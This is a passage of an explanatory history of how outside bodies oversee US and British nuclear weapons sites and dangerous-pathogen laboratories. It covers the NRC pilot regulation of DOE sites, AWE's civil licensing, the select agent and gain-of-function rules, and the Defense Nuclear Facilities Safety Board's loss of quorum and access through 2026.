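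It gave the board credit for its technical staff and flexibility, but thought the board was too small, and too weak without enforcement powers. Either the NRC or a larger, restructured board could become the nuclear regulator. OSHA would take over most worker safety, and the Environmental Protection Agency would keep its existing environmental work.

DiNunno sat on the committee and dissented. In a letter to its chairmen, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1995) published, he wrote that the committee's discussions had shown "considerable diversity of ideas as to fixes". His main objection was that the committee was criticizing the department for how it used to operate. He argued that most of the contamination dated from a time when no outside body oversaw the department, and that states and the EPA now controlled its hazardous waste and some of its radioactive releases. By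 his account, the department regulated itself only in a limited area of nuclear materials.

DiNunno was right that contamination from the 1950s proves little about how the department behaved in 1995. But the department still regulated its own reactors, plutonium buildings and warhead handling, where the worst accidents could happen. Its slow response to the board's recommendations was more recent evidence, and supported the committee's position.

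### Ten years to full licensing

O'Leary asked a working group of federal officials, most of them from her department, how to carry out the committee's advice. In December 1996 the group gave her two main options. The NRC and the board could share the work permanently, for a combined $50 million to $60 million a year, or the NRC could take over all of it, for $150 million to $200 million a year. O'Leary chose to have the NRC take over.

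The department would hand over oversight of its sites to the NRC in stages after Congress passed the necessary law. In the first five years, the NRC would take on the research and nuclear energy facilities and a few defence and cleanup facilities. The rest of the cleanup facilities would follow in years six to ten, and the weapons plants would come last. The board would keep overseeing whatever the NRC had not yet taken on, and its remaining staff would then join the NRC.

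The NRC's commissioners voted in March 1997 to support the plan, ten years after the agency had told Congress it didn't want the job. But O'Leary had left office, and Peña preferred to test the idea before asking for a law. GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) quotes officials who called this a "more business-like" approach and denied that the department had changed its mind. GAO disagreed. The department had committed in its 1994 strategic plan to seek outside regulation as soon as possible, but in its 1997 plan it promised only to evaluate the costs and benefits.

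### Pretend regulation at three sites

The two agencies signed an agreement on 21 November 1997, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) told Peña that a joint team would visit the first site the following week. The agencies planned to simulate regulation at six to ten sites over two years. NRC staff would examine each site as though it needed a licence, but their findings would have no legal force.

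They completed three: the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge, and a basin at Savannah River that stored used reactor fuel. None had a working reactor, a weapons plant or heavily contaminated buildings. GAO objected that such facilities had prompted the demand for a regulator, and that defence and cleanup sites made up 80 per cent of the complex. The department had also picked sites partly because their contractors were willing. Berkeley's managers volunteered because they were confident they would do well.

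The choice of sites made the cost of regulation almost impossible to predict. The NRC calculated that it could regulate Berkeley with a fifth of one employee's time, whereas in 1995 it had estimated that the whole complex would take 1,100 to 1,600 extra staff. When GAO raised the problem, the department replied that later trials would cover all the important issues and that the Safety Board was already overseeing the defence plants.

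The NRC's chairman, Dicus (1999), reported in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities* that there was no significant obstacle to regulating civilian sites like these three. The NRC found nothing at them that needed urgent correction. It could have licensed Berkeley and the Oak Ridge centre immediately, and the Savannah River basin after some changes. Some rules would have needed adapting, however. The NRC normally expects an operator to clean up a site for unrestricted use when its licence ends, which made little sense where the government would be storing radioactive waste indefinitely.

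OSHA, which ran separate trials at Berkeley and Oak Ridge, found more to criticise. It recorded 75 violations at Oak Ridge, 54 of them serious, including two that needed immediate correction. It would have fined Oak Ridge $75,000 and Berkeley $58,000. OSHA said it would expect much the same at a commercial site of similar size. The laboratories were therefore no worse than private industry, but an inspector could still find dozens of hazards that the department's own system had left in place.

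The department and the NRC had agreed to write a joint report on the trial, but they disagreed about the costs and wrote separate reports. The department estimated that moving the three sites to NRC regulation would cost $7 million to $23 million, and possibly up to $75 million more at Berkeley. Jones (1999) presented GAO's analysis of these estimates to a House subcommittee in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* and called the estimates inflated.

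The $75 million was for dismantling two disused accelerators, which the laboratory had planned to do anyway. The department took the figure from a 1992 document and didn't use newer data from laboratory staff that showed about half that cost. The NRC had also said it would probably let Berkeley take its time dismantling the accelerators, because they posed little risk. At Oak Ridge, the department counted $4 million for radiation alarms that the NRC would probably not have required. The NRC estimated its own costs for the three sites at about $2 million for the transition and less than $1 million a year for inspections.

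### The board's defence of advice

In 1997 Congress asked the Safety Board what the board's role should be if Congress decided to bring in a regulator. The board replied in November 1998 that Congress should not bring one in. Its report is the fullest defence of advice over regulation produced in the dispute, and it deserves to be taken seriously even though O'Leary's plan would have abolished the board.

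The board put national security first. It thought opponents of nuclear weapons would use the hearings, appeals and lawsuits that can come with an NRC licence. It pointed to a private uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana, whose owners had failed to get a licence after several years of hearings. If the same happened to a weapons plant, a safety regulator and a group of protesters could in effect overrule the president and Congress on a matter of defence. The board also quoted the government's recent argument in court that even a modest delay to its programme for maintaining warheads could have a serious effect.

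The board also argued on practical grounds that, because the department already supervised the contractors who did the work, the NRC would be "a regulator regulating the regulator regulating the contractors". It added that fining the department would take money from the cleanup the department had failed to do, and that refusing it a licence would stop work the country had decided it needed. The board believed the department's real weakness was a shortage of good engineers, which a regulator could not supply by punishing badly run plants.

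The board was also cheap, having spent about $127 million in nine years, an average of less than $15 million a year. It cited the department's estimate that complying with NRC regulation would cost it between $3.9 billion and $7.4 billion, on top of the NRC's own costs. The board could also point to results: the standards had improved, contractors were signing authorisation agreements, and no secretary had turned the board down.

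The argument about delay is the strongest of these, but Congress could have addressed it in the way it wrote the law. The board noted that the president had the power to override the hazardous waste law, and that nobody could challenge that power in court. Congress could have written a similar power into a nuclear safety law, or limited the hearings. The board also worried about citizens' lawsuits, but NRC rules didn't allow citizens to sue to enforce a licence. Congress would have had to add that right, as the Ahearne committee wanted.

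The board compared its own budget, which paid for advice on the defence sites, with the NRC's estimate for full regulation of the whole complex, so the two figures were not comparable. It gave little attention to the cheaper option of sharing the work with the NRC. The estimates in the billions came from the same department whose figures for three easy sites GAO later criticized in detail, although the weapons plants were older and more contaminated and would certainly have cost far more per site.

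The board's claims about safety were more modest than its conclusion, since it conceded that any outside regulator could reasonably have been expected to bring about the same improvements. It also defended the department's record with injury statistics, as the department's supporters had in 1987. It listed the adviser's interest "in safety and in the success of the overseen activity" as one of the advantages of advice. The board thought it was a drawback that a regulator has no stake in whether the plant meets its targets, while the Ahearne committee thought this was the reason to have a regulator.

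The board's position may still have been sincere. It had opposed outside regulation in 1994, well before anyone in the department proposed closing the board, and its members had more direct experience of the weapons plants than the NRC or the committee did, as Conway told Congress. But Congress had asked the board to judge a plan that would have closed it, and the board was never likely to recommend its own replacement.

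### Why the department dropped the plan

The plan needed an act of Congress, but the department never sent Congress a bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee, the committee that mattered most, would have resisted one. It had designed the board and praised its work as effective and cheap. In 1996 the committee dismissed the Ahearne report for failing to grasp the danger of a weakened deterrent, and warned of the burdens that "intervenors, lawyers, and the members of the judiciary" might impose. Supporters of regulation, such as Daniel Schaefer, the chairman of a House energy subcommittee, had less influence over the weapons budget.

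The NRC was not eager to regulate the department and would do so only if it had enough money and people. Its staff was the smallest it had been in 20 years, and Dicus told Congress that the public would gain nothing if the work distracted the agency from civilian plants.

That left the energy secretary as the plan's main sponsor, and there had been two new secretaries since O'Leary's decision. In September 1998 the department assured GAO that it would propose outside regulation for at least some of its research laboratories. Two months later Richardson replied to a draft of the board's report with a letter saying he understood its concerns (Department of Energy, 1998). On 19 February 1999 he told the Senate that there would be no legislation at all. He wrote that the trial had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits and that the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh them.

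Richardson's reasons don't fit the trial's results very well. According to Jones, the department's reports concentrated on costs and hardly examined the benefits, while both regulators concluded that their presence could improve safety. The trial had found no serious obstacle at the three sites, but it had produced no evidence about the weapons plants. Richardson could reasonably have asked for a better trial, or gone ahead with the research laboratories, where the evidence was good. Jones suggested that Congress could still regulate such laboratories itself.

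In March 2000 Representative Thomas Bliley of Virginia tried again, with a bill to put the defence sites under the NRC and abolish the board the following year. At the hearing, Conway compared the board to the Marine Corps, an elite force that someone was always proposing to merge into the army. The bill failed. GAO's *Observations on Using External Agencies to Regulate Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2002) records that the department was by then "neutral", because the secretary did not have enough information to decide.

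## Licensing British warhead sites and controlling dangerous pathogens, 1976 to 2026

Britain put its warhead sites under civil nuclear licences in July 1997, while the US Energy Department was still deciding how to test outside regulation. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes, maintains and dismantles British nuclear warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire. It had needed no licence until then because the work belonged to the state, much as at Hanford. The United States controlled laboratories that handle dangerous microbes in two other ways, through conditions on research money and a law that applies to anyone who possesses certain microbes.

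### How a contractor brought a licence to Aldermaston

An Act of Parliament binds the Crown (here, central government) only if it says so or clearly implies it. In Hansard (1993), the record of Parliament's proceedings, a minister declined to list every law from which the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) could have claimed immunity, because the list would take too much effort. Government policy was to comply anyway wherever this was "appropriate and practicable", which left the government to judge when compliance met that description.

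The *Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991* prepared for a private company to run the sites. Until then, warhead work had been an "undertaking" of the defence secretary. The change of operator mattered because a contractor doing weapons work for the government needs no licence in the United States but can need one in Britain. The *General Agreement between Ministry of Defence and Office for Nuclear Regulation* explains that British licensing law does not apply where the ministry itself controls nuclear work, but does apply where a company controls it under contract, even if the ministry owns everything on the site. The naval dockyards at Devonport and Rosyth had already lost their exemption this way, and their nuclear facilities had been licensed since privatisation (Hansard, 1989).

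Hunting-BRAE took over as AWE's contractor on 1 April 1993 but worked without a nuclear licence for four years. The change of operator removed the main legal reason for the exemption, though the plutonium was no more dangerous than before. However, the 1991 Act had given the contractor its own privileges and immunities under the licensing law. In 1995 the government, the company and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate agreed to license both sites during 1997, according to Hansard (1995). The UK government's *The Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991 Amendment Order 1997* (1997) rewrote that part of the Act on 1 July, the day the licence took effect. In Hansard (1997), the defence minister Lord Gilbert promised regular inspections under "the same regulatory regime as civil nuclear sites".

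### What the licence leaves to the ministry

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a public corporation outside the Ministry of Defence, later took over the inspectorate's work. The licence it enforces has 36 standard conditions. HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* explains that breaking one is an offence, and that most of them require the operator to devise and follow "adequate arrangements" for some part of the work, such as supervising it or modifying a plant. AWE therefore writes its own procedures, but ONR now decides whether they are adequate. One condition also lets ONR order an operation to shut down.

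The law keeps ONR out of warhead design. The *Letter of Understanding* (2026) between ONR and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), which is part of the ministry, puts the boundary at the point in assembly where plutonium or uranium comes close to explosives. Beyond that point, DNSR regulates the safety of the weapon. DNSR (2021) calls its system of authorisation "closely equivalent to Licensing", with 36 conditions that follow ONR's as far as possible. The ministry is again checking its own work, though the rules may be nearly the same, and it is doing so at a step where an accidental explosion could scatter plutonium. ONR still regulates the building and enforces ordinary workplace safety law at this stage, and under the older agreement it kept the right to investigate fully any incident on the sites.

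That agreement between the Ministry of Defence and ONR also shows how a civilian regulator can work without seeing secret evidence. If AWE needed to know how a warhead would respond to a particular kind of accident, the ministry could supply the answer without the evidence behind it. If ONR had doubts, DNSR would confirm that a proper justification existed, and ONR would ask no further. ONR could grant permissions without reference to the ministry, but it had to show the ministry a draft before publishing anything about the weapons programme. The ministry then had to justify any deletions.

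The Crown exemption still applies to sites the ministry runs itself. The naval base on the Clyde, home of the submarines that carry the warheads, needs DNSR's authorisation but no licence.

### Permissions and improvement notices at AWE

Hunting-BRAE had a poor start as a licence holder. edie's *Managers of UK Atomic Weapons Establishment prosecuted for radioactive pollution* reports that the Environment Agency successfully prosecuted it over radioactive discharges. In a separate case, the company was fined £8,000 after plutonium contaminated two workers. It maintained that AWE had "an excellent safety record", but it then failed to win a renewal of its contract. After Hunting-BRAE, AWE still had trouble meeting the inspectorate's requirements, especially at Burghfield, according to Wilson (2008) in *Renewing Trident*, a critical account of the establishment.

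ONR usually enforces safety rules through improvement notices, which order an employer to correct a failing by a deadline. In March 2017 it served identical notices on both sites, partly because AWE did not properly control changes to its management documents. ONR's *Regulator requires improvements at Atomic Weapons Establishment* (2017) says the notices followed a series of shortfalls at earlier inspections. Document control matters for safety in a warhead plant because workers follow the documents when they do physical work.

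In October 2024 ONR served another notice, after workers assembling a test unit at Aldermaston damaged an explosive component by not following the handling procedure. ONR (2024) gave AWE until 20 August 2025 to comply. ONR closed the notice that month, and its *AWE complies with improvement notice* (2025) adds that work in the facility could not cause a radiological risk. ONR issued this notice under general workplace safety law, which also binds the ministry, so the episode shows the value of an outside inspector more than that of a nuclear licence.

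The licence is distinctive because it lets ONR check AWE's work before anything goes wrong. AWE must stop at agreed points, known as hold points, until ONR has examined its safety case, a written argument that the work will be safe. After a periodic review found safety shortfalls at the uranium facility, AWE needed ONR's agreement in 2021 to put a new safety case into effect. The same year, AWE asked to begin testing, without nuclear material, a new plant for assembling and dismantling warheads. ONR's assessor found no shortfall that would prevent this and recommended that ONR agree. ONR's *Assessment of the Atomic Weapons Establishment's (AWE) Site Safety Justification* (2022) describes another hold point that AWE had to pass that year, for the safety case covering the whole of Aldermaston.

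The public can follow some of this regulation, which people living near Hanford in the 1960s had no similar way to do. ONR published a report on six months of regulation at both sites and sent it to a local liaison committee, whose meetings the inspectors usually attend (ONR, 2025). ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2025) summarises an inspection of the plutonium facility, which earned a green rating for how it controls and supervises operations. In February 2026 inspectors examined the explosives unit, with the stated aim of holding AWE to account "on behalf of the public" (ONR, *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston*, 2026).

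Licensing has added steps to warhead work but has not stopped it. AWE has to wait for permissions that it once did not need, and rewriting a safety case takes time. The sites were still building and maintaining warheads in 2026, 29 years after the licence took effect, and ONR's *AWE Aldermaston* lists the site as needing only routine attention on safety. The American Safety Board had warned Congress that protesters could use licensing hearings to block defence work. In these British cases, however, AWE applied in writing and ONR's specialists assessed the applications.

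A less flattering explanation is that ONR avoids disrupting weapons work. ONR admits in its guidance that regulating the defence sites is "not straightforward", partly because the government gives priority to keeping a nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times. The stated purpose of the Ministry of Defence and ONR's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) includes "safe and assured delivery of the deterrent". Having agreed to that purpose, ONR might hesitate to order a long shutdown, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is holding back or is satisfied with the sites' safety. Britain also has far fewer weapons plants than the United States. Still, its experience is hard to reconcile with the claim that a country can't license its warhead plants and keep its warheads.

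### Research money with safety conditions

Scientists make recombinant DNA by splicing together genetic material from different organisms. In 1973, when the technique was new, some of them feared it might turn a harmless bacterium into one that caused an epidemic. They asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that laboratories should match their precautions to the supposed risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, issued guidelines based on this principle on 23 June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes four levels of containment, the strictest with airlocks and protective clothing.

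NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, but it could decide which ones to fund. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, stresses in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that NIH had issued guidelines, not regulations. A laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grant. At first they bound only research that NIH supported, and other federal agencies then adopted them for their own grants. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution taking federal money for any recombinant DNA research must now follow the guidelines in all such research, including projects with other funding. A local biosafety committee reviews the work.

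A funder can change its conditions faster than a legislature can amend a statute. By 1978 NIH had found its rules too strict, and it loosened them repeatedly as evidence accumulated. In 1981 it exempted experiments with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 per cent of studies used. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of recombinant DNA research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident. That may reflect a small hazard more than effective guidelines, since Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reported that many people already thought the early fears exaggerated.

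The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected at the time that NIH should not regulate research it was paying for. NIH's conflict of interest was like the Atomic Energy Commission's but milder, because NIH could choose among many laboratories and had no production quota. It also opened its advisory committee's meetings to the public.

The larger gap in the guidelines was private work. In May 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new statute could extend them to every laboratory in the country. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills between 1976 and 1979, some of which would have licensed laboratories, but none passed. Congress also took no action on a 1980 bill that would only have required laboratories outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work. *Pathogen Security* credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first.

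Accounts differ on how private companies behaved. The National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories to comply. Johnson, writing much closer to the events, says most companies chose to comply. This fits better with Fredrickson's remark that using the agencies' existing powers had been "helpful in exploring an alternative" to a law. Some local governments went further than the federal government. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed its own ordinance in 1977, with standards that Time's *Doomsday* called only slightly stricter than NIH's.

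NIH is now replacing the guidelines but would still rely on its funding to enforce them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to cover nearly all biomedical laboratory work with biohazards, including natural disease-causing microbes. Institutions would need NIH's approval of a written assurance every four years and would have to post incident reports on a public website. The policy would not cover institutions without NIH funding, and NIH is asking for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

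### A duty that begins with possession

Congress eventually passed a law covering work with the most dangerous microbes, regardless of who funds it. The Federal Select Agent Program covers a list of "select agents", such as Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Security Management's *Containment Strategies* (2018) traces the programme to fears of bioterrorism in the 1990s and early 2000s. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it for human diseases, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service runs it for diseases of livestock and crops.

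The first select agent rules, made under a 1996 law, regulated transfers between laboratories. A laboratory that already held anthrax and did not transfer it did not have to register. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the rules to possession and use. Since then, a laboratory's duties have begun when it holds a listed agent, even if it never sells a product, publishes a paper or sends a sample to anyone.

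To hold a select agent, a laboratory must register with one of the two agencies for up to three years at a time, say which agents it has and what it will do with them, and name an official responsible for compliance. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal and other records. Inspectors can arrive without notice, and the agencies can suspend or revoke a registration, so registration works much like a licence. The 2002 law set civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration is punishable by up to five years in prison.

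Possession suits prosecution because a search can establish it. Without exceptions, though, the rule would apply to every hospital that tests a patient for plague. A diagnostic laboratory that identifies a select agent is therefore exempt if it reports the agent and transfers or destroys it, normally within seven days. Very small amounts of listed toxins are also exempt. The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* reported 276 laboratories in the programme in 2017, few enough to inspect properly, at least in principle.

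### Accidents in the government's own laboratories

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory passed on anthrax bacteria that its staff wrongly believed they had killed, and dozens of workers may have been exposed. On 11 July, after further lapses emerged, CDC stopped shipping high-hazard material from its high-containment laboratories. The same month, staff found decades-old vials of smallpox in a Food and Drug Administration storage room on the NIH campus. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years, as GAO later told Congress.

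These accidents showed that the possession trigger works only if people know what they possess. Nobody registers vials they have forgotten, and a laboratory that thinks its anthrax is dead sees no reason to apply the rules for live anthrax. Inspectors who work from the laboratory's inventory are likely to make the same mistakes.

They also raised the old question of who was checking the government. In July 2014 GAO described oversight of high-containment laboratories as fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. GAO later reviewed eight departments that ran such laboratories and made 33 recommendations, including that departments report inspection results to senior officials.

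GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) then judged the Select Agent Program against five elements of effective oversight, including independence, as GAO had once judged the bills for the weapons complex. The programme fell short: it was not "structurally distinct and separate from all of the laboratories it oversees", according to the finding quoted in Food Safety News' *GAO says USDA needs to tighten up policies at certain labs* (2017). CDC, for example, ran some of the laboratories that had just had accidents and also helped run the programme that regulated them. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for better oversight of high-containment labs* adds that the programme was short of staff and needed to focus more on the riskiest work.

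The programme is therefore stricter with private companies than with its own parent agencies. The 1976 guidelines work the other way, since they bind anyone who receives government funding. Britain and Canada avoid part of the problem by regulating all hazardous pathogens with a focus on safety, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*.

### After the executive order of May 2025

The government had meanwhile added a third layer of rules, for experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. A policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which says the previous administration allowed what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. The order suspended federal funding for this research and gave officials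 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

They took more than a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that is intended or substantially likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist a vaccine, if the result could do serious harm to society. For research that only might produce one of these outcomes, a new body must review the proposal before an agency can fund it. The policy calls this body an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and it makes recommendations to those agencies.

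The sanctions are heavier than those in the 1976 guidelines. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The terms of each award must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue an institution that certified falsely.

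SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules fear the wording is too vague. The government deliberately moved from a list of pathogens to a judgement about consequences. A judgement can cover a microbe that nobody has made yet, which a list can miss, but it is less clear than a list because two honest scientists may disagree about whether an experiment "could" cause serious harm.

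Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their internal review panels. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that projects NIH paused in June 2025 stay suspended until agencies finish their guidance and review arrangements. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is banned only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

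The policy does not change the Select Agent Program, so a privately funded laboratory still has to register before it works on anthrax. If the laboratory modifies a microbe that is not on the program's list, the work may fall outside both the program and the policy. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report each year on risky research funded by others. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though the policy warns that refusing may count against it if it later applies for a grant. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute. The committee of federal agencies reached the same conclusion about recombinant DNA in 1977.

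## The Safety Board loses members and access, 2001 to 2026

In 2019 Congress strengthened the Safety Board's right to see the Energy Department's records. But by November 2026 the board had only one of its five members and couldn't issue a formal recommendation, and the department was refusing to give it information that the board's staff had received for years. An overseer that can't order work to stop relies on other people to fill its seats, open their files and answer its letters, and they can stop doing so without any change in the law.

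### The order of May 2018

In 1996 the department and the board together wrote a manual on how officials and contractors should deal with the board. A 2001 version stayed in force until May 2018, when the department replaced it with Order 140.1. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) reports that the department used some of the board's comments but did not work with the board on the text, partly because it considered the order an internal document.

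The order told officials to speak to the board "with one voice" and kept some sensitive information from it, ProPublica reported. It let the department decide what the board needed to see. It also excluded site workers from its definition of the public, whose safety the board exists to protect.

Under that definition, the board no longer had jurisdiction over a building that could poison its own workers but not the neighbours. ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) reported that the order could remove 71 per cent of the buildings from the board's jurisdiction. The board's technical staff thought these included the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground waste repository in New Mexico. An official replied that the board would keep some access to the lower-hazard buildings. But the change affected much of the board's work, since half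 of its 41 technical reports had dealt explicitly with worker safety.

Dan Brouillette, the deputy energy secretary, defended the order at a board hearing in August 2018. He said the old manual was out of date and had blurred the line between the department, which owns and regulates the plants, and its outside advisers. His concern about blurred roles was reasonable, because if a plant manager treats a board engineer's remark as an instruction, it becomes unclear who is responsible for the result. But the department could have told its managers that such remarks were not instructions, without limiting what the board could read.

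According to Insurance Journal (2018), board staff testified at the same hearing that they had struggled since May to get information, including about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at the laboratory's plutonium facility. Department officials refused to suspend the order and denied that they were changing their approach to safety. In December the energy secretary wrote to the board that the order did not hinder its work.

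### What the auditors found and Congress changed

In December 2019, before the auditors had finished, Congress amended the board's statute to put the safety of employees and contractors expressly within its mission. It also limited the secretary to refusing access only when a person lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties. In June 2020 the department issued a revised order, 140.1A, again without settling the board's remaining objections.

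In October 2020, a GAO audit found that the 2018 order had restricted the board's access in ways the statute at the time did not allow. The order also broke with long practice, for example on whether board staff could attend certain safety meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. As GAO noted, an agency may change its practices if it gives a reasoned explanation, but it may not add exceptions to an act of Congress.

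The auditors also worried about future access, because the amended statute still let the secretary refuse it in some cases. Board officials feared that the department would interpret this clause broadly and withhold information they had always received. GAO recommended that the two agencies agree in writing on what the clause meant, and that the department train its staff better. The department accepted the first recommendation and rejected the second.

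The two agencies signed an agreement in February 2022 and added details that June. The department refused none of the board's requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28* (2022). In July 2025 the board again told Congress that it had no refusals to report.

### The board's own failings

The department's 2018 order tried to narrow the board's jurisdiction, and the board was in poor shape to resist it. That year the board paid for an outside review by the National Academy of Public Administration. The *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018) concluded that the board had "recently underperformed in its essential mission". Board members did not trust one another or work together, disagreed about the board's mission and even its jurisdiction, and drew the staff into their disputes.

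The number of letters, reports and recommendations that the board sent to the department had fallen sharply over several years. Department officials, board members and others told the academy that the board's dealings with the department had never been worse, so the fall did not necessarily mean that the plants had become safer. Three earlier independent reports had described the same dysfunction under different members, so a few difficult personalities can't explain all of it. The academy still thought the board's work as important as at any time in its 30 years, and called Order 140.1 a "supremely important challenge" to it.

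The board later fixed many of these problems. In September 2025 GAO found that it had fully addressed 36 of the 41 recommendations that GAO, the academy and the board's inspector general had made about its management. Its survey score for employee engagement and satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. But the board spent 18 months on a staffing plan that didn't say who would do what by when, and almost 60 per cent of its roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review. These faults are ordinary in a small agency, and they don't explain why the department would withhold a schedule from it.

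### One member out of five

Presidents of both parties left seats empty, and the board last had all five members in 2017. According to GAO, the lowest number of members seated at any point in the year fell to four in 2018, three from 2019 to 2022, and two from 2023 to 2025.

The appointment process makes this worse. Both members serving in mid-2025 had waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty. Patricia Lee, a radiation safety specialist, had therefore lost nearly two years of her term by the time she joined in July 2024.

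The 2019 amendment also contributed by stopping members from staying on after their terms ended, except to preserve the board's three-member quorum. Officials told GAO that the aim was to remove members who couldn't cooperate, and every member from the time of the 2018 review has since left. The exception stopped applying in January 2025, when the chair, Joyce Connery, retired and the board lost its quorum. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, therefore had to leave when his term ended that October. Lee was then the only member, with a term that runs to October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The other seats were still empty a year later. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), held on 12 November, criticized the White House for not nominating enough members.

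Without a quorum the board can't hold hearings or issue formal recommendations, so it can no longer oblige the secretary to answer in public. It has presumably also lost its emergency route to the president, which begins with a recommendation. Its latest formal recommendation, numbered 2023-1, dates from January 2024. In it, the board told the department that Los Alamos had not analysed some of the accidents that could happen while moving radioactive material around the site, such as a vehicle going over a cliff.

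The board's staff of about 110 still inspect the sites, and some are based permanently at five of the ten. Before Summers left, he delegated some of his powers, including the power to require reports from the department, as he and Lee explained in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright (DNFSB (2025)). It is less clear how long such delegated powers last. GAO interprets the statute to mean that after a year without a quorum, the agency can offer essentially only non-binding advice. That year ended on 31 January 2026.

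Some career officials have cited the missing quorum to explain why the department did not respond to requests. In an April 2026 letter to Wright, DNFSB (2026) replied that the secretary's duty to cooperate doesn't depend on a quorum. The board has a stronger case when it asks for existing documents than when its staff demand new reports. Some of the overdue work is unrelated to the vacancies. For example, the department had promised a new nuclear safety order by December 2024 in response to a 2020 recommendation, and in July 2026 it still owed the board work on that recommendation.

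The department accepted every recommendation in the board's first 20 years, but it rejected one from 2019 about the tritium facilities at Savannah River. A serious accident there, such as a fire after an earthquake, could give nearby workers a significant dose of radiation. The board then asked for a yearly report on safety improvements at the facilities. The report due in April 2026 had not arrived by July.

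### What the department refused in 2026

In January 2026 DNFSB told Congress that the secretary had not formally refused any of its requests, although replies were late. Lee's next letter to Congress, dated 10 July, described the most significant access problems in the board's history and listed eight explicit refusals in six months. All eight came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department agency that runs the weapons work.

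| What the board asked for | NNSA's answer |
|---|---|
| To listen to a regular call with all sites about safety and operations | Only for NNSA and its contractors; it sent the slides |
| Managers' fortnightly reports from the Nevada test site | Supplied with parts blacked out |
| The Nevada site's schedule of work on its safety analyses | Supplied with parts blacked out |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12 at Oak Ridge | Contain internal deliberations |
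| To attend planning meetings about repairs and upgrades | Too early in the decision, and mostly about other kinds of building |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | Strictly for internal purposes |
| To attend council meetings on subcritical experiments in Nevada | Not invited, after an internal review |
| The schedule of those experiments | Goes beyond the board's mission |

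Two of the eight refusals were partial, because the board received the Nevada documents with some information removed. NNSA said it had removed only information about buildings that were not defence nuclear facilities. The board can't check this without seeing the removed information, and a report on a site's fire brigade, for instance, might concern both kinds of building.

The refusal over Pantex is harder to defend. The department had exempted a storage area and a planned facility there from its own basic rule on nuclear safety analysis, and it refused to let the board read the technical reviews that supported the decision.

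DNFSB also listed "constructive denials", its term for requests that nobody had formally refused but that had gone unanswered for too long. One concerned the electrical testers that Pantex uses when it assembles and dismantles warheads. The testers check that safety components work, but a faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. The board's staff had asked for 33 documents. On 11 March NNSA paused its help with the review while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction, and four months later it had not announced a decision. The department had also finished a study of how it makes plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, but had not shared it with the board.

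### The department's reasons

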